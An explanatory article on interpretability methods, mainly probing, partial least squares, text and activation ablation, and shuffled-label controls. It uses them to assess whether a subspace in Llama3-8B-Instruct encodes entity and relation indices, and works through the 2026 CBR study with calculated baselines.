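# How ablation and shuffled-data controls test whether a subspace in a language model encodes relations

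## Hidden states, subspaces and what it means to encode a relation

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. To answer a question about a passage, the model has to keep the passage's facts apart, such as who was born where and who lives where. Interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside such networks, have found small parts of a model's internal state that correlate with these facts. They have a harder time telling whether those parts record the relations themselves or something that accompanies them in the test passages, such as word order. Most of the evidence on that question comes from control experiments.

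The definitions need only one short passage:

> Eric was born in Portland and lives in Boston. Ian was born in Austin and lives in Berlin.

### Activations, projections and probes

A language model splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) uses Llama3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

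Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so an activation is a running sum (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Part of the update comes from attention, which carries information from one token to another. The rest comes from a component that transforms each token's vector separately. By the middle layers, the activation at "Boston" can therefore hold information about "Eric" and "lives in" as well as the city.

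In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at "Boston" therefore cannot reflect anything about Ian, whose sentence comes later. Editing Ian's sentence leaves every activation in Eric's sentence unchanged, so a test that edits only the later part of a passage can change activations only from the edit onward.

A direction in activation space is itself a list of 4,096 numbers, w. Multiplying w and an activation h entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, w·h, which measures how far h lies along w. A subspace is a small set of directions. Projecting h onto it replaces the 4,096 numbers with a handful, one for each direction. Researchers can also delete a direction, and Barez and colleagues give the formula:

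h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If a hidden state had three numbers instead of 4,096, deleting the direction (1, 0, 0) from (3, 4, 1) would change only the first number, giving (0, 4, 1).

How does anyone know which directions to look at? The usual tool is a probe, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes as an auxiliary predictor that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, at a chosen token and layer, while the model itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes ŷ = w·h + b, so fitting it yields a direction along with the predictions. If the labels y are numbers, the usual score is

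R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the labels. Suppose the labels for Portland, Boston, Austin and Berlin are 1, 2, 1 and 2. A probe that outputs 1.1, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.8 makes squared errors of 0.10 in total, against a spread of 1.00 in the labels, and R² is 0.90. A probe that outputs 1.5 every time scores 0. One that outputs 3, 4, 3 and 4 puts the cities in perfect order but misses by 2 each time, and its R² is −15.

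A probe can therefore rank positions well even when its R² is negative. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found this in small models that match brackets, as reported in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. On strings unlike those in training, their probes still ranked positions roughly correctly, although R² fell below zero.

### Triples, binding and the two indices

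A relational triple (e, r, a) consists of an entity, a relation and an attribute, such as (Eric, lives in, Boston). Binding is whatever links the three, so that the model answers a question about where Eric lives with Boston rather than Portland or Berlin. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, point out that the model's weights cannot store these links because the facts are new in each passage, so the activations have to represent them.

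Dai and colleagues label each attribute with two numbers. The entity index gives the order in which entities first appear in the passage, so Eric is 1 and Ian is 2. The relation index does the same for relation types, so "was born in" is 1 and "lives in" is 2. Portland is therefore labeled [1, 1], Boston [1, 2], Austin [2, 1] and Berlin [2, 2].

Each relation type keeps the same relation index for the rest of the passage. If the second sentence were "Ian lives in Berlin and was born in Austin", Berlin would come first among Ian's facts but still have relation index 2.

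### What else could look like a relation index

Suppose a probe predicts the relation index almost perfectly. The subspace behind it could carry any of several things.

Token position is the crudest alternative explanation. The four cities are the 5th, 9th, 14th and 18th words of the passage. Subtracting 9 from the positions of the two cities in Ian's sentence gives 5 and 9 again, and these values correspond to the relation index. A linear probe can do this subtraction if the activations contain both the position and the entity index.

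Within-entity position counts the facts stated for one entity, whatever they are about. Boston is Eric's second attribute, and Berlin is Ian's second. In the example passage, this count equals the relation index for every city, so no probe could distinguish the two.

A probe could predict the relation from the attribute word alone if, for example, Boston and Berlin appeared more often as homes than as birthplaces in the training passages. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem for grammar, where a probe for grammatical category may detect the word's identity and infer the category from that. Randomly assigning cities to relations removes the correlation on average, though some of it can remain in a small sample.

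A probe may also predict order from the wording or meaning of the relation. "Lives in" leaves a trace in the activation at "Boston", and if every passage introduces birthplaces first, a probe that separates this trace from that of "was born in" can predict order without any record of it in the activation. This applies to the templates of Dai and colleagues, whose passages about cities start from a table that lists every person's birthplace, home, loved city and disliked city, in that order.

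Last comes the reading that the label itself suggests, the order in which the passage introduced its relation types.

These interpretations predict the same value for the original passage but different values when the text changes. The table shows the value a probe would read at the name of Ian's home city if the subspace carried only one kind of information.

| What the subspace carries | A filler sentence opens the passage | "Toronto" replaces "Berlin" | Ian's two facts trade places | Ian's birthplace disappears | Both people's facts trade places |
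|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | rises | same | falls | falls | falls |
| Within-entity position | same | same | 2 becomes 1 | 2 becomes 1 | 2 becomes 1 |
| The attribute word | same | changes | same | same | same |
| Wording or meaning of the relation | same | same | same | same | same |
| Order of introduction | same | same | same | same | 2 becomes 1 |

Reordering or cutting Ian's facts is a good way to test whether the value reflects within-entity position. It doesn't separate the meaning of "lives in" from its place in the order of introduction, because the value would stay the same under either reading. Separating those two requires changing the order from the first sentence on, as in the last column, or using different passages that introduce the same relations in different orders. A paraphrase such as "resides in" also helps separate wording from meaning within the fourth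 reading, since it changes only the wording.

In real activations, a subspace of several directions could hold two or three of these quantities at once, and an edit would then shift the value partway.

### Decodable, used, relational

Papers in this area make three claims that need different evidence, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

In the weakest sense, a subspace encodes a relation if the relation can be decoded from it. A probe's high score on passages outside its training set supports this only when compared with a baseline. A probe with thousands of weights can fit nearly any labels if there are few examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can also do well by memorising which word goes with which label. Researchers therefore train a second probe on random labels and compare the scores.

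A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, which a probe's success does not establish. Sharma and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on strings of nested brackets, where the nesting depth at each point is known. Probes recovered the depth fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but deleting the depth directions from the hidden state did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the attention link between a closing bracket and its partner cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen link. The models may still use the depth directions, because further interventions suggested that these directions help set up the attention link. The models are also tiny, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

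A model can also use information that a probe barely detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision models that count objects, reports that swapping certain middle-layer states between images flips the answer, even though a probe recovers little about the count from those states. If deleting information leaves the answer unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the model wasn't using what was deleted. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route.

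The third claim, that the information is relational, does not follow from the other two. A model could store within-entity position in the subspace and rely on it for every answer, without representing the difference between "lives in" and "was born in" there. Disturbing the subspace would still disrupt the model's answers.

To count as relational, a value should stay with the relation when position, word and neighbouring facts change, and it should differ when only the relation differs. Two of the five readings meet both conditions. A trace of the relation's meaning clearly does. The order of introduction does too, though less obviously, because the model has to recognise a relation to assign its index, even though the index itself is an arbitrary tag. For example, to give Berlin a 2 when it comes first in Ian's sentence, the model has to treat "lives in" as the same relation that came second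 in Eric's. Counting facts within a sentence doesn't require the model to recognise the relation.

### Two kinds of ablation, two kinds of shuffling

"Ablation" means removal, but papers use the word for removing quite different things. The relation-removal test of Dai and colleagues uses text ablation. They delete some relations and their attributes from the passage before the model reads it, then test whether the activations of the remaining attributes keep their arrangement. Sharma and colleagues use activation ablation, removing a subspace of the hidden state while the model runs on the unchanged text, to test whether its answers get worse.

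Text ablation can help show what information a subspace carries, but it doesn't directly test whether the model uses that information. Activation ablation can show that the model uses the subspace, without identifying what information it uses. The meaning of "survives ablation" therefore depends on the type of ablation. Surviving text ablation counts in favour of a relational code, while surviving activation ablation suggests that the model may not need the subspace.

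"Shuffling" also refers to two different controls. In order-shuffled text, the passage states the same relations in a different order, but the index labels stay the same, so Berlin keeps its label of 2 wherever it moves. The activations change, and a good score means that the decoded value did not simply follow the new position. With shuffled labels, the researcher reassigns the index labels at random without changing the text or the activations. The labels then have no meaningful relationship to the activations, so a good score would mean that the probe can fit noise. Dai and colleagues use both controls and call the second a random-label control.

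### From binding IDs to several relations per entity

Feng and Steinhardt began with texts that give one fact per person, such as that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they called a binding ID, to the activations of both the entity (Alice) and its attribute (France). For the k-th pair, the attribute's activation is f(a) + b(k), where f(a) depends on the word and b(k) only on the pair. The entity's activation is also the sum of a word term and a pair term, but it has its own versions of both.

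If the sum is right, adding and subtracting vectors should change which attribute is bound to which entity. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the activations of the second and first attributes over many passages, which cancels the words and leaves the difference between the tags. They then added this vector to the first attribute's activation and subtracted it from the second's. LLaMA-30B's accuracy on the original questions fell from 99% or more to 3% or less, as expected if the model now paired Alice with Bangkok. Swapping the entities' tags in the same way had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to 97% or more. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

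Feng and Steinhardt also moved the activations to other positions by editing the part of the computation that marks a token's position. The answers barely changed, which is evidence that the tag is not the raw token position.

When a passage contains only one relation, though, a tag only has to mark a pair as first or second. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) described a tag of this kind in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. Their passages put seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M"). They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, to the activations of the box names in the questions. The boxes lined up along one direction by order of mention, which they called an ordering ID. Pushing the activation of "Box Z" along that direction changed the model's answer from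 coffee to stone, and pushing it further changed the answer to map.

Two of their controls carry over directly to the later work. To separate order from token position, they put filler words of varying length before the passage. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and almost not at all with filler length. They also rewrote the passages to keep the objects and boxes in the same order but remove the relation between them, so that the coffee and Box Z, for example, were just lying around. The correlation between the values of objects and boxes dropped only slightly, and they concluded that the subspace mainly encodes order. The subspace therefore held little information about the relation, even though it was decodable and intervening on it changed the model's answers.

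Order turned out to be only part of the mechanism. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups of entities. They built pairs of texts in which the model would give a different answer depending on whether it used the group's position in the list, the word in the question, or a direct pointer to the answer. In Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, position dominated at the two ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of behaviour in the middle, where the model relied mainly on the other two methods. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) finds that the hidden state after a question follows the order of facts rather than of names.

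Much of this research used passages in which each entity had one fact, or in which every entity's facts took the same form, so a single counter could label the pairs. In 2026, Dai and colleagues used standard passages that give each of three entities four relations, for a total of twelve attributes. Answering a question about these passages requires identifying both the entity and the relation, so they fitted a subspace, the CBR subspace, to predict the entity index and the relation index together.

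## Reading the indices from activations, and the shuffled-label control

### The passages

Dai and colleagues built each passage from a table with three entities as rows and four relations as columns. They filled the twelve cells with different words, turned the table into template sentences, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite those sentences as a short story. In one table, Brad's row contains Paris, Houston, London and Detroit, and the story begins "Brad, born in Paris, now lives in Houston." They made 1,000 stories in each of five categories.

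| Category | Entities | Relations, in table order | Words available as attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | products | manufactured in, designed in, exported to, banned in | 23 |
| Cities | people | birthplace, home, loved city, disliked city | 20 |
| Jobs | people | current, dream, previous, disliked | 16 |
| Objects | people | created, bought, sold, favourite | 51 |
| Personal relationships | people | spouse, child, teacher, boss | 47 |

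The word lists are short, and every word is a single token. A story about jobs uses 12 of the 16 available jobs, so an average job appears in 750 of the 1,000 stories. If the words go into the cells at random, that job appears in each of the twelve cells about 62 times, so knowing the word gives almost no information about either index.

Dai and colleagues ran the stories through Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B is an Alibaba model with 36 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers, the same as in Llama3-8B-Instruct. Each category yields 12,000 attribute activations per layer, each with a label such as [2, 3].

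### Partial least squares

They predicted the indices with partial least squares (PLS), a form of regression that first reduces the activations to a few numbers. Ordinary regression finds the combination of all 4,096 activation values that gives the smallest error, whereas PLS adds one direction at a time until the researcher decides to stop.

Let H be the matrix of activations, with one row per attribute, and let Y be the matrix of labels, with one column for the entity index and one for the relation index. PLS subtracts the mean from every column. It then looks for two vectors of length 1, w with 4,096 entries and c with two, that maximise

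cov(Hw, Yc)

Hw gives the position of every activation along the direction w, and Yc is a weighted mix of the two indices. Their covariance is large when the activations vary a lot along w and that variation follows the indices. The solution for w is the leading left singular vector of HᵀY, a table of 4,096 rows and two columns that records how each number in the activation varies with each index.

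PLS then computes the score t = Hw for every attribute, uses t to predict H and Y, and subtracts those predictions. It repeats the search on what remains. After k rounds it has k directions, called components. It returns a projection, which defines the CBR subspace and reduces any activation to k numbers, and a linear formula that converts those numbers into the two predicted indices.

As a small example, suppose that hidden states had three numbers and that, after subtracting the means, the cities in the passage about Eric and Ian had these activations:

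- Portland: (−2, −1, 5)
- Boston: (−2, 1, −5)
- Austin: (2, −1, −5)
- Berlin: (2, 1, 5)

The first number varies with the entity index, the second with the relation index, and the third has zero covariance with both. The first PLS direction is (1, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 1, 0), and these two components together predict both indices perfectly.

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses its directions without using the labels, so it would start with the third number, which varies most. A regression on one principal component would predict nothing here, a regression on two would recover only the entity index, and matching PLS would take all three. For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran regressions based on PCA and on independent component analysis (ICA), which also ignores the labels and looks for directions along which the activations vary independently of one another.

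### How well the indices can be read

PLS gave near-perfect fits in all five categories and both models, with accuracy levelling off at about two to five components. The signal was strongest in layers 10 to 20, peaking at or near layer 15, and weaker in early layers such as 5 and late ones such as 25. PCA regression also peaked in the middle layers. Dai and colleagues therefore used layer 15 and two to five components for most of their later experiments.

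They also replaced the indices 1, 2, 3 and 4 with other increasing sequences: 1, 3, 9, 27; 1, 4.64, 21.54, 100; and 1, 5, 30, 100. PLS could predict all of these, though slightly less well than the original indices. They concluded that the activations preserve the order of the indices rather than their exact values.

Dai and colleagues report only increasing sequences, which can't establish that on their own. If the four relation indices lay at even intervals along a single direction, the best linear prediction of 1, 3, 9, 27 from that direction would have an R² of 0.84, and the other two sequences would reach 0.76 and 0.82. Higher scores would require at least one more direction. If the model instead gave each relation its own tag, and the tags pointed in unrelated directions, a linear probe could assign any four numbers to them, in any order. A sequence that goes up and down, such as 2,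 4, 1, 3, would distinguish the two cases, because the evenly spaced indices would give an R² of 0 and the unrelated tags would give a score close to 1.

The same doubt applies to their plots. When they projected the activations onto the first two PLS components, the attributes formed a grid, with the entity index increasing in one direction and the relation index in another. But PLS fits its directions to the labels, so four unrelated tags would also line up as 1, 2, 3, 4. An ordered pattern along a principal component is better evidence of order, because PCA doesn't use the labels. Dai and colleagues used PCA to find the ordering ID in 2024, but in passages with one relation, and they noted that they had not analysed how the relation affects that subspace.

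### Fitting noise

Dai and colleagues also fitted their regressions to random indices and plotted the scores next to those for the real indices. The arithmetic of ordinary regression shows why such a comparison is necessary.

Take the 12,000 activations from one category and shuffle the labels among them. An ordinary regression has 4,096 weights to adjust, plus a constant. If p is the number of weights and n the number of activations, then the expected R² on the data used for fitting is

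p / (n − 1) = 4,096 / 11,999 ≈ 0.34

The regression appears to explain a third of the variance in labels that have no relationship to the activations. With 500 stories instead of 1,000, it would appear to explain 68%. With 341 stories, or 4,092 activations, it could fit any labels perfectly.

Using only a few components reduces overfitting in PLS but doesn't prevent it, because PLS uses the labels to set all 4,096 entries of each direction. If the activations varied equally in every direction, a single component fitted to one column of random labels would reach an R² of about p / (n + p), which is 0.25 here. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the figure. PCA regression overfits far less, because it uses the labels to set only one weight per component. With 14 components, the most that Dai and colleagues plot in an earlier version of the paper,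 the expected R² on random labels is about 0.001. Overfitting therefore can't explain why PCA regression peaks in the middle layers.

The remedy is to score the regression on passages not used to fit it. Assuming normally distributed activations, the ordinary regression in the example would then score about −0.5 on random labels instead of 0.34, because its 4,096 useless weights add error to every prediction.

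Dai and colleagues do not state whether they held out any stories when they scored the main fits, or how they combined the scores for the two indices into one R². Scikit-learn, the software library they used, takes a plain average by default. A probe that recovered the entity index perfectly and the relation index not at all would then score 0.5. Weighting by each index's variance would lower that score to 0.35. The choice makes little difference to a near-perfect fit, since a plain average of 0.95 requires at least 0.90 on each index. It matters more at 0.8, roughly the score they report when they alter the passages, because a plain average of 0.8 could mean 1.0 for the entity index and only 0.6 for the relation index.

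Other results in the paper make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the main fits. Projections fitted to one category can partly predict the indices in another. Dai and colleagues also fitted a projection to the training set of Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with labelled relations, and scored it on the separate development set, with shuffled indices as a baseline. R² was highest for the 50 documents most similar to the training set, and they claim a recoverable signal only where contexts are similar.

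Another test used a different language model, Tulu-2-13B, and passages that give the genders of a nurse and a CEO only indirectly, through where each lives. The projection identified the right person from the activation at "male" or "female" in 95% of cases when the genders matched the stereotype and in 94% when they didn't. This result is held out, since the projection came from passages with different words, but it covers only the entity index.

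The twelve attributes in a story share a context, so a random split of the 12,000 activations would put parts of the same story in both the training and test sets. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, avoided this problem with hidden states from chains of written reasoning. They kept all the states from one question together, so that no probe was tested on a chain it had trained on.

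A stricter split also accounts for the resemblance between stories from the same template. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) wrote eight types of scenario to study how models assign blame. They trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth, to reduce the advantage a probe gets from shared templates. A similar split of the CBR stories would hold out some of the attribute words or one way of phrasing the relations.

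### Control tasks and selectivity

Plain shuffling of the labels usually brings a probe's score on held-out data to chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) is a typical example. Its probes distinguish three states of the evidence available to a model, with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 across 13 models. After shuffling, the average accuracy was 0.332, about what guessing among three classes would give.

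A score at chance doesn't rule out that the probe could have succeeded by memorising a list of words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a baseline for this. They used the language model ELMo and probes that predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has. For the control task, they assigned each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe can do well on this task in new sentences only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

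A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network learned arbitrary tags much more easily. Limiting its hidden layer to 10 units instead of 1,000 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4 points.

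*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in a control task, so the ideal model for the task just memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects both how accurately a probe predicts the labels and how hard they are to extract.

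A more basic problem is that the activations contain the word's identity, which determines the control tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, although another test had suggested that it was the probe least able to learn a task by itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure at every stage of training. The activations do carry some of that structure, and carry more of it as training continues, but word identity is easier to read, so low selectivity is poor evidence that a property is absent.

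Hewitt and Liang's control would probably be misleading for the CBR stories. It would give each of the 20 cities one random index pair for all 1,000 stories. The activation at "Boston" almost certainly identifies Boston, and a linear probe with 4,096 weights could learn 20 arbitrary pairs. The probe might then score as well on the random pairs as on the real ones, which would put selectivity near zero. But if cities move between cells at random, the city's name can't explain the score on the real pairs, so plain shuffling suits this design better.

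Even a simple random baseline needs the right label frequencies. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) studies models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Its control answers are drawn evenly from A, B, C and D, but A is the correct answer to 71 of the 191 questions. A probe that always chose A would get 37% on the real answers and about 25% on the random ones, so it would appear to have 12 points of selectivity without using any information from the activations. The paper's main result, a selectivity above 25 points at the position where the model forms its answer, is well above that. In the CBR design, every story has each index pair once, so the labels are balanced and it hardly matters whether the control labels are shuffled or freshly drawn.

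### Choosing what to shuffle

Researchers increasingly restrict a shuffle to preserve a known feature of the data. The score then measures how much that feature can explain by itself.

A shuffled-label control can exchange labels only within groups. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), which tests whether image models group words by meaning, shuffles the category labels among words of similar length. If word length explained the grouping, the shuffled scores would stay high. The paper computes a p-value as (r + 1) / (R + 1), where R is the number of shuffles and r is the number that score at least as high as the real labels. If none of 2,000 shuffles scores that high, p is about 0.0005.

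Researchers should refit the probe after each shuffle. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) compared two ways of testing probes for signs that a model had seen a benchmark during training. Resampling the test items while keeping the fitted probe fixed produced false alarms in up to 9% of simulations with no real effect. Shuffling the labels and refitting kept the rate at 2%. Researchers should also repeat the choice of layer. If they report the best of 32 layers for the real labels, they should take the best of 32 for the shuffled ones.

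A control can also shuffle labels by whole sequence. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains small models to track a changing state, such as the arrangement of three objects after a series of swaps. Its control gives each sequence the complete list of labels from another sequence, which preserves any link between position and label. Three objects have six possible arrangements, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.167. Control accuracy stayed at about 0.177, and position alone accounts for the small excess. The real probe scored 0.938 on the transformer version.

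Position would account for much more in the CBR stories. In each category, the sample story that Dai and colleagues print from the main data gives all twelve attributes in table order. If the other stories do the same, the seventh attribute always has the label [2, 3], and every story has the same list of labels. The table shows the held-out R² to expect from three kinds of shuffle if the activations carried only an attribute's place in the story, from 1 to 12, in a form that a linear probe could fully decode.

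| What the researcher shuffles | Entity index | Relation index |
|---|---|---|
| All labels, among the 12,000 attributes | about 0 | about 0 |
| Relation indices, among the four attributes of one entity | about 1 | about 0 |
| Whole lists of labels, between stories | about 1 | about 1 |

Swapping whole lists would leave every label unchanged, so the control score would equal the real one. Shuffling all the labels would produce a large gap between the real and control scores, even though these imagined activations contain no information about relations.

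### When another variable follows the labels

The gap appears because shuffling the relation index y breaks its link both to the activation h and to a confound z, such as within-entity position. A probe therefore loses its score whether it was reading y or z.

If a probe reads only a rival variable z, its R² on the real labels y is the square of the correlation between z and y. When z and y always coincide, R² is 1 on the real labels and about 0 on shuffled ones, just as it would be for a probe that reads the relation index itself. Beating shuffled labels on held-out passages rules out chance and memorisation and shows that the activations carry something correlated with the index. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but that holds only if no rival variable predicts the labels equally well.

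In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained probes to detect whether a video model had received the footage it needed to answer a question. When all the negative examples came from before the relevant event, a baseline that knew only the elapsed time scored 0.950, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A shuffled-label control would not have revealed this problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and elapsed time. When they drew negative examples from both before and after the event, the baseline's score fell to 0.527. The probes still scored between 0.733 and 0.905 across seven models, which is much better evidence than a comparison with shuffled labels alone.

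Baselines like the clock use surface features, which a researcher can compute without the model's later layers. Braun argues that a probe trained to separate two sets of texts will use anything that separates them. Braun therefore requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. The baseline also has a margin of error. In Braun's tests, the p-value of one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once the calculation included uncertainty in the correction.

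*World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context, as its surface baseline. It predicts the model's activations from those vectors, subtracts the prediction, and probes what is left. One control removes a random subspace that accounts for the same amount of variance, and another repeats the procedure with the word vectors assigned to the wrong items. A drop in the probe's score counts as evidence about the words only if it exceeds the drop in both controls.

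Some surface features that a probe relies on become apparent only when it is tested on different data. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions, with shuffled labels as a sanity check. Performance, measured on the same scale as for the video probes, fell by only about 0.03 on unfamiliar medical specialties but by 0.21 on questions from a different exam. They rewrote those questions in the style of the original exam and found that style did not explain the loss. They conclude that part of the information the probes use is specific to the dataset rather than medical knowledge.

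For the CBR stories, the word-only baseline is a probe on the vectors before the first layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct. There, the vector at "Boston" depends only on the token, because the model introduces position later, through attention. If the words are in random cells, this probe should score about 0.

Place in the story is a much stronger baseline. Used as a single number from 1 to 12, it predicts the entity index with an R² of 0.90 and the relation index with an R² of only 0.10. The relation score is low because a straight line fits poorly to a pattern that repeats every four attributes. When the stories keep to table order, a lookup table from place to label gets both indices right every time. Even an R² of 1 on these stories therefore can't distinguish a relation index from a count of attributes.

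## Removing and reordering relations in the text

When every story follows table order, an attribute's relation index always equals its within-entity position. Dai and colleagues separated the two by editing the stories without changing the labels.

### The two edits

They kept the first entity's facts intact and changed those of the second and third. In their city example, the first person is Ross and the second is Eric. Originally, Eric comes from Portland, lives in Boston, loves Dallas and dislikes Chicago. For the ablated version, they removed Boston and Chicago along with their relations, so the story says only that Eric comes from Portland and loves Dallas. For the shuffled version, they kept all four cities but swapped the first and third, along with their relations, so that Eric loves Dallas, lives in Boston, comes from Portland and dislikes Chicago, in that order.

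| City | Relation to Eric | Relation index | Position, original | Position, ablated | Position, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | birthplace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | home | 2 | 2 | removed | 2 |
| Dallas | loved city | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicago | disliked city | 4 | 4 | removed | 4 |

The relation index stays the same because Ross's sentences come first and still introduce the four relations in the original order. A probe fitted to the original stories should output 3 at Dallas in all three versions if it follows the relation, but 3, then 2, then 1 if it counts Eric's facts.

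Dai and colleagues test whether the relation index records the order in which the story introduced its relations or only reflects the surface order of the tokens. They do not list a third hypothesis, that the index encodes the relation's meaning, although it predicts the same values as the order of introduction in all of these stories.

The edits also change the wording. Eric "loves" Dallas in the original, has "a deep affection" for it in the ablated version and "a fondness" for it in the shuffled one. If a probe still works after the edit, it can't depend on one particular verb. If its score drops, either the new wording or the new order could be the cause.

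### Plots and transferred projections

Dai and colleagues plotted the attributes before and after each edit, for all five categories and both models. Individual points moved, but the attributes stayed arranged in a grid.

For the plots in their appendix, they refitted the projection to the edited stories. Since PLS fits its directions to the labels, the refitted projection could produce the same grid from quite different directions. For example, if every shuffled story gives the second entity's facts in the order 3, 2, 1, 4, the fifth attribute always has the label [2, 3], so the projection could recover that label from position alone. The plots therefore show that the indices are still decodable after the edit, but not that the subspace is the same.

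A second test by Dai and colleagues does address this. They fitted a projection to one version of the stories and used it, without refitting, to predict the indices in another. R² was around 0.8 in both directions between the original and edited stories, and was similar across the five categories and both models. They also report that steering, which moves an activation along the subspace to change the model's answer, works similarly on the edited and original stories.

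These transfers used 15 components, although accuracy on the original stories had levelled off at two to five. The plots show only two directions, so the directions they omit could hold much of the information behind the 0.8 result. Fifteen directions are also more than enough to hold some information about both the relation and the position.

### What a fact counter would score

A score of 0.8 looks high compared with 0, but a probe that used no information about relations could also score well on some of these transfers. Dai and colleagues give no baseline for a probe that only counts facts, but we can calculate one from the printed example.

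Suppose that the activation at each attribute carries its within-entity position exactly, and nothing else that helps to predict the relation index. Suppose also that every shuffled story swaps the same two facts as Eric's does, for both the second and third entities. In the original stories, position and relation index are equal, so regression learns the formula

predicted relation index = position

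On a shuffled story, this formula makes no errors for Ross. For Eric, it gives 1 instead of 3 at Dallas and 3 instead of 1 at Portland, for a squared error of 4 + 4 = 8. The third person adds another 8. The twelve relation indices have a total spread of 15 around their mean, so

R² = 1 − 16/15 ≈ −0.07

On an ablated story, the same formula is wrong once for each edited person, giving 2 instead of 3 at the loved city. The squared errors sum to 2 and the squared deviations of the eight remaining labels from their mean sum to 9.5, so R² is 1 − 2/9.5, or about 0.79.

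The regression can also be fitted to the altered stories and tested on the originals. When fitted to the ablated stories, it adds 0.25 to the position, which reduces accuracy on the originals only slightly, to an R² of 0.95. Position and index are more weakly related in the shuffled stories, so the regression fitted to them has a slope of 7/15 instead of 1, and its R² on the originals is 0.72.

Dai and colleagues report a single R² for both indices. The last column below assumes that the probe also recovers the entity index perfectly and that this R² is a plain average of the two scores.

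| Fitted to | Scored on | Relation index only | Average with a perfect entity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ablated | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Ablated | Original | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Shuffled | Original | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Original | Shuffled | −0.07 | 0.47 |

In three of the four transfers, a probe that only counted facts would score higher than the 0.8 that Dai and colleagues report, so these three scores are not evidence against the position interpretation. Only the transfer from original to shuffled stories distinguishes the two interpretations, and its score of about 0.8 is well above the 0.47 expected from counting.

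This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact shuffle or the method of averaging. If each story put the facts of its second and third entities in a random order, the counter would do even worse on the shuffled stories, with an R² of −0.33 on the relation index and an average of 0.33. Weighting each index by its variance would lower the counter's combined score in the example from 0.47 to 0.30.

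The ablated stories are more useful for testing another explanation, that the subspace encodes a running count of attributes across the whole story. Removing two of Eric's cities moves the third person's first city from ninth place to seventh. In the original stories, the seventh attribute has the label [2, 3], so a probe that had memorised the label for each place would assign this city to Eric and get its relation wrong. On the ablated stories, it would score 0.64 on the entity index and 0.37 on the relation index, an average of 0.50, so a score of 0.8 is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

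### How much position could remain

Ruling out a pure counter leaves open a mixture. In the original stories, a trace of the relation and a trace of the position predict the labels equally well, and a regression has no reason to prefer one to the other. It will usually put some weight on both. The value it reads is then

(1 − λ) × relation index + λ × position

where λ is the share that comes from position. This formula is exactly right for the original stories whatever λ is.

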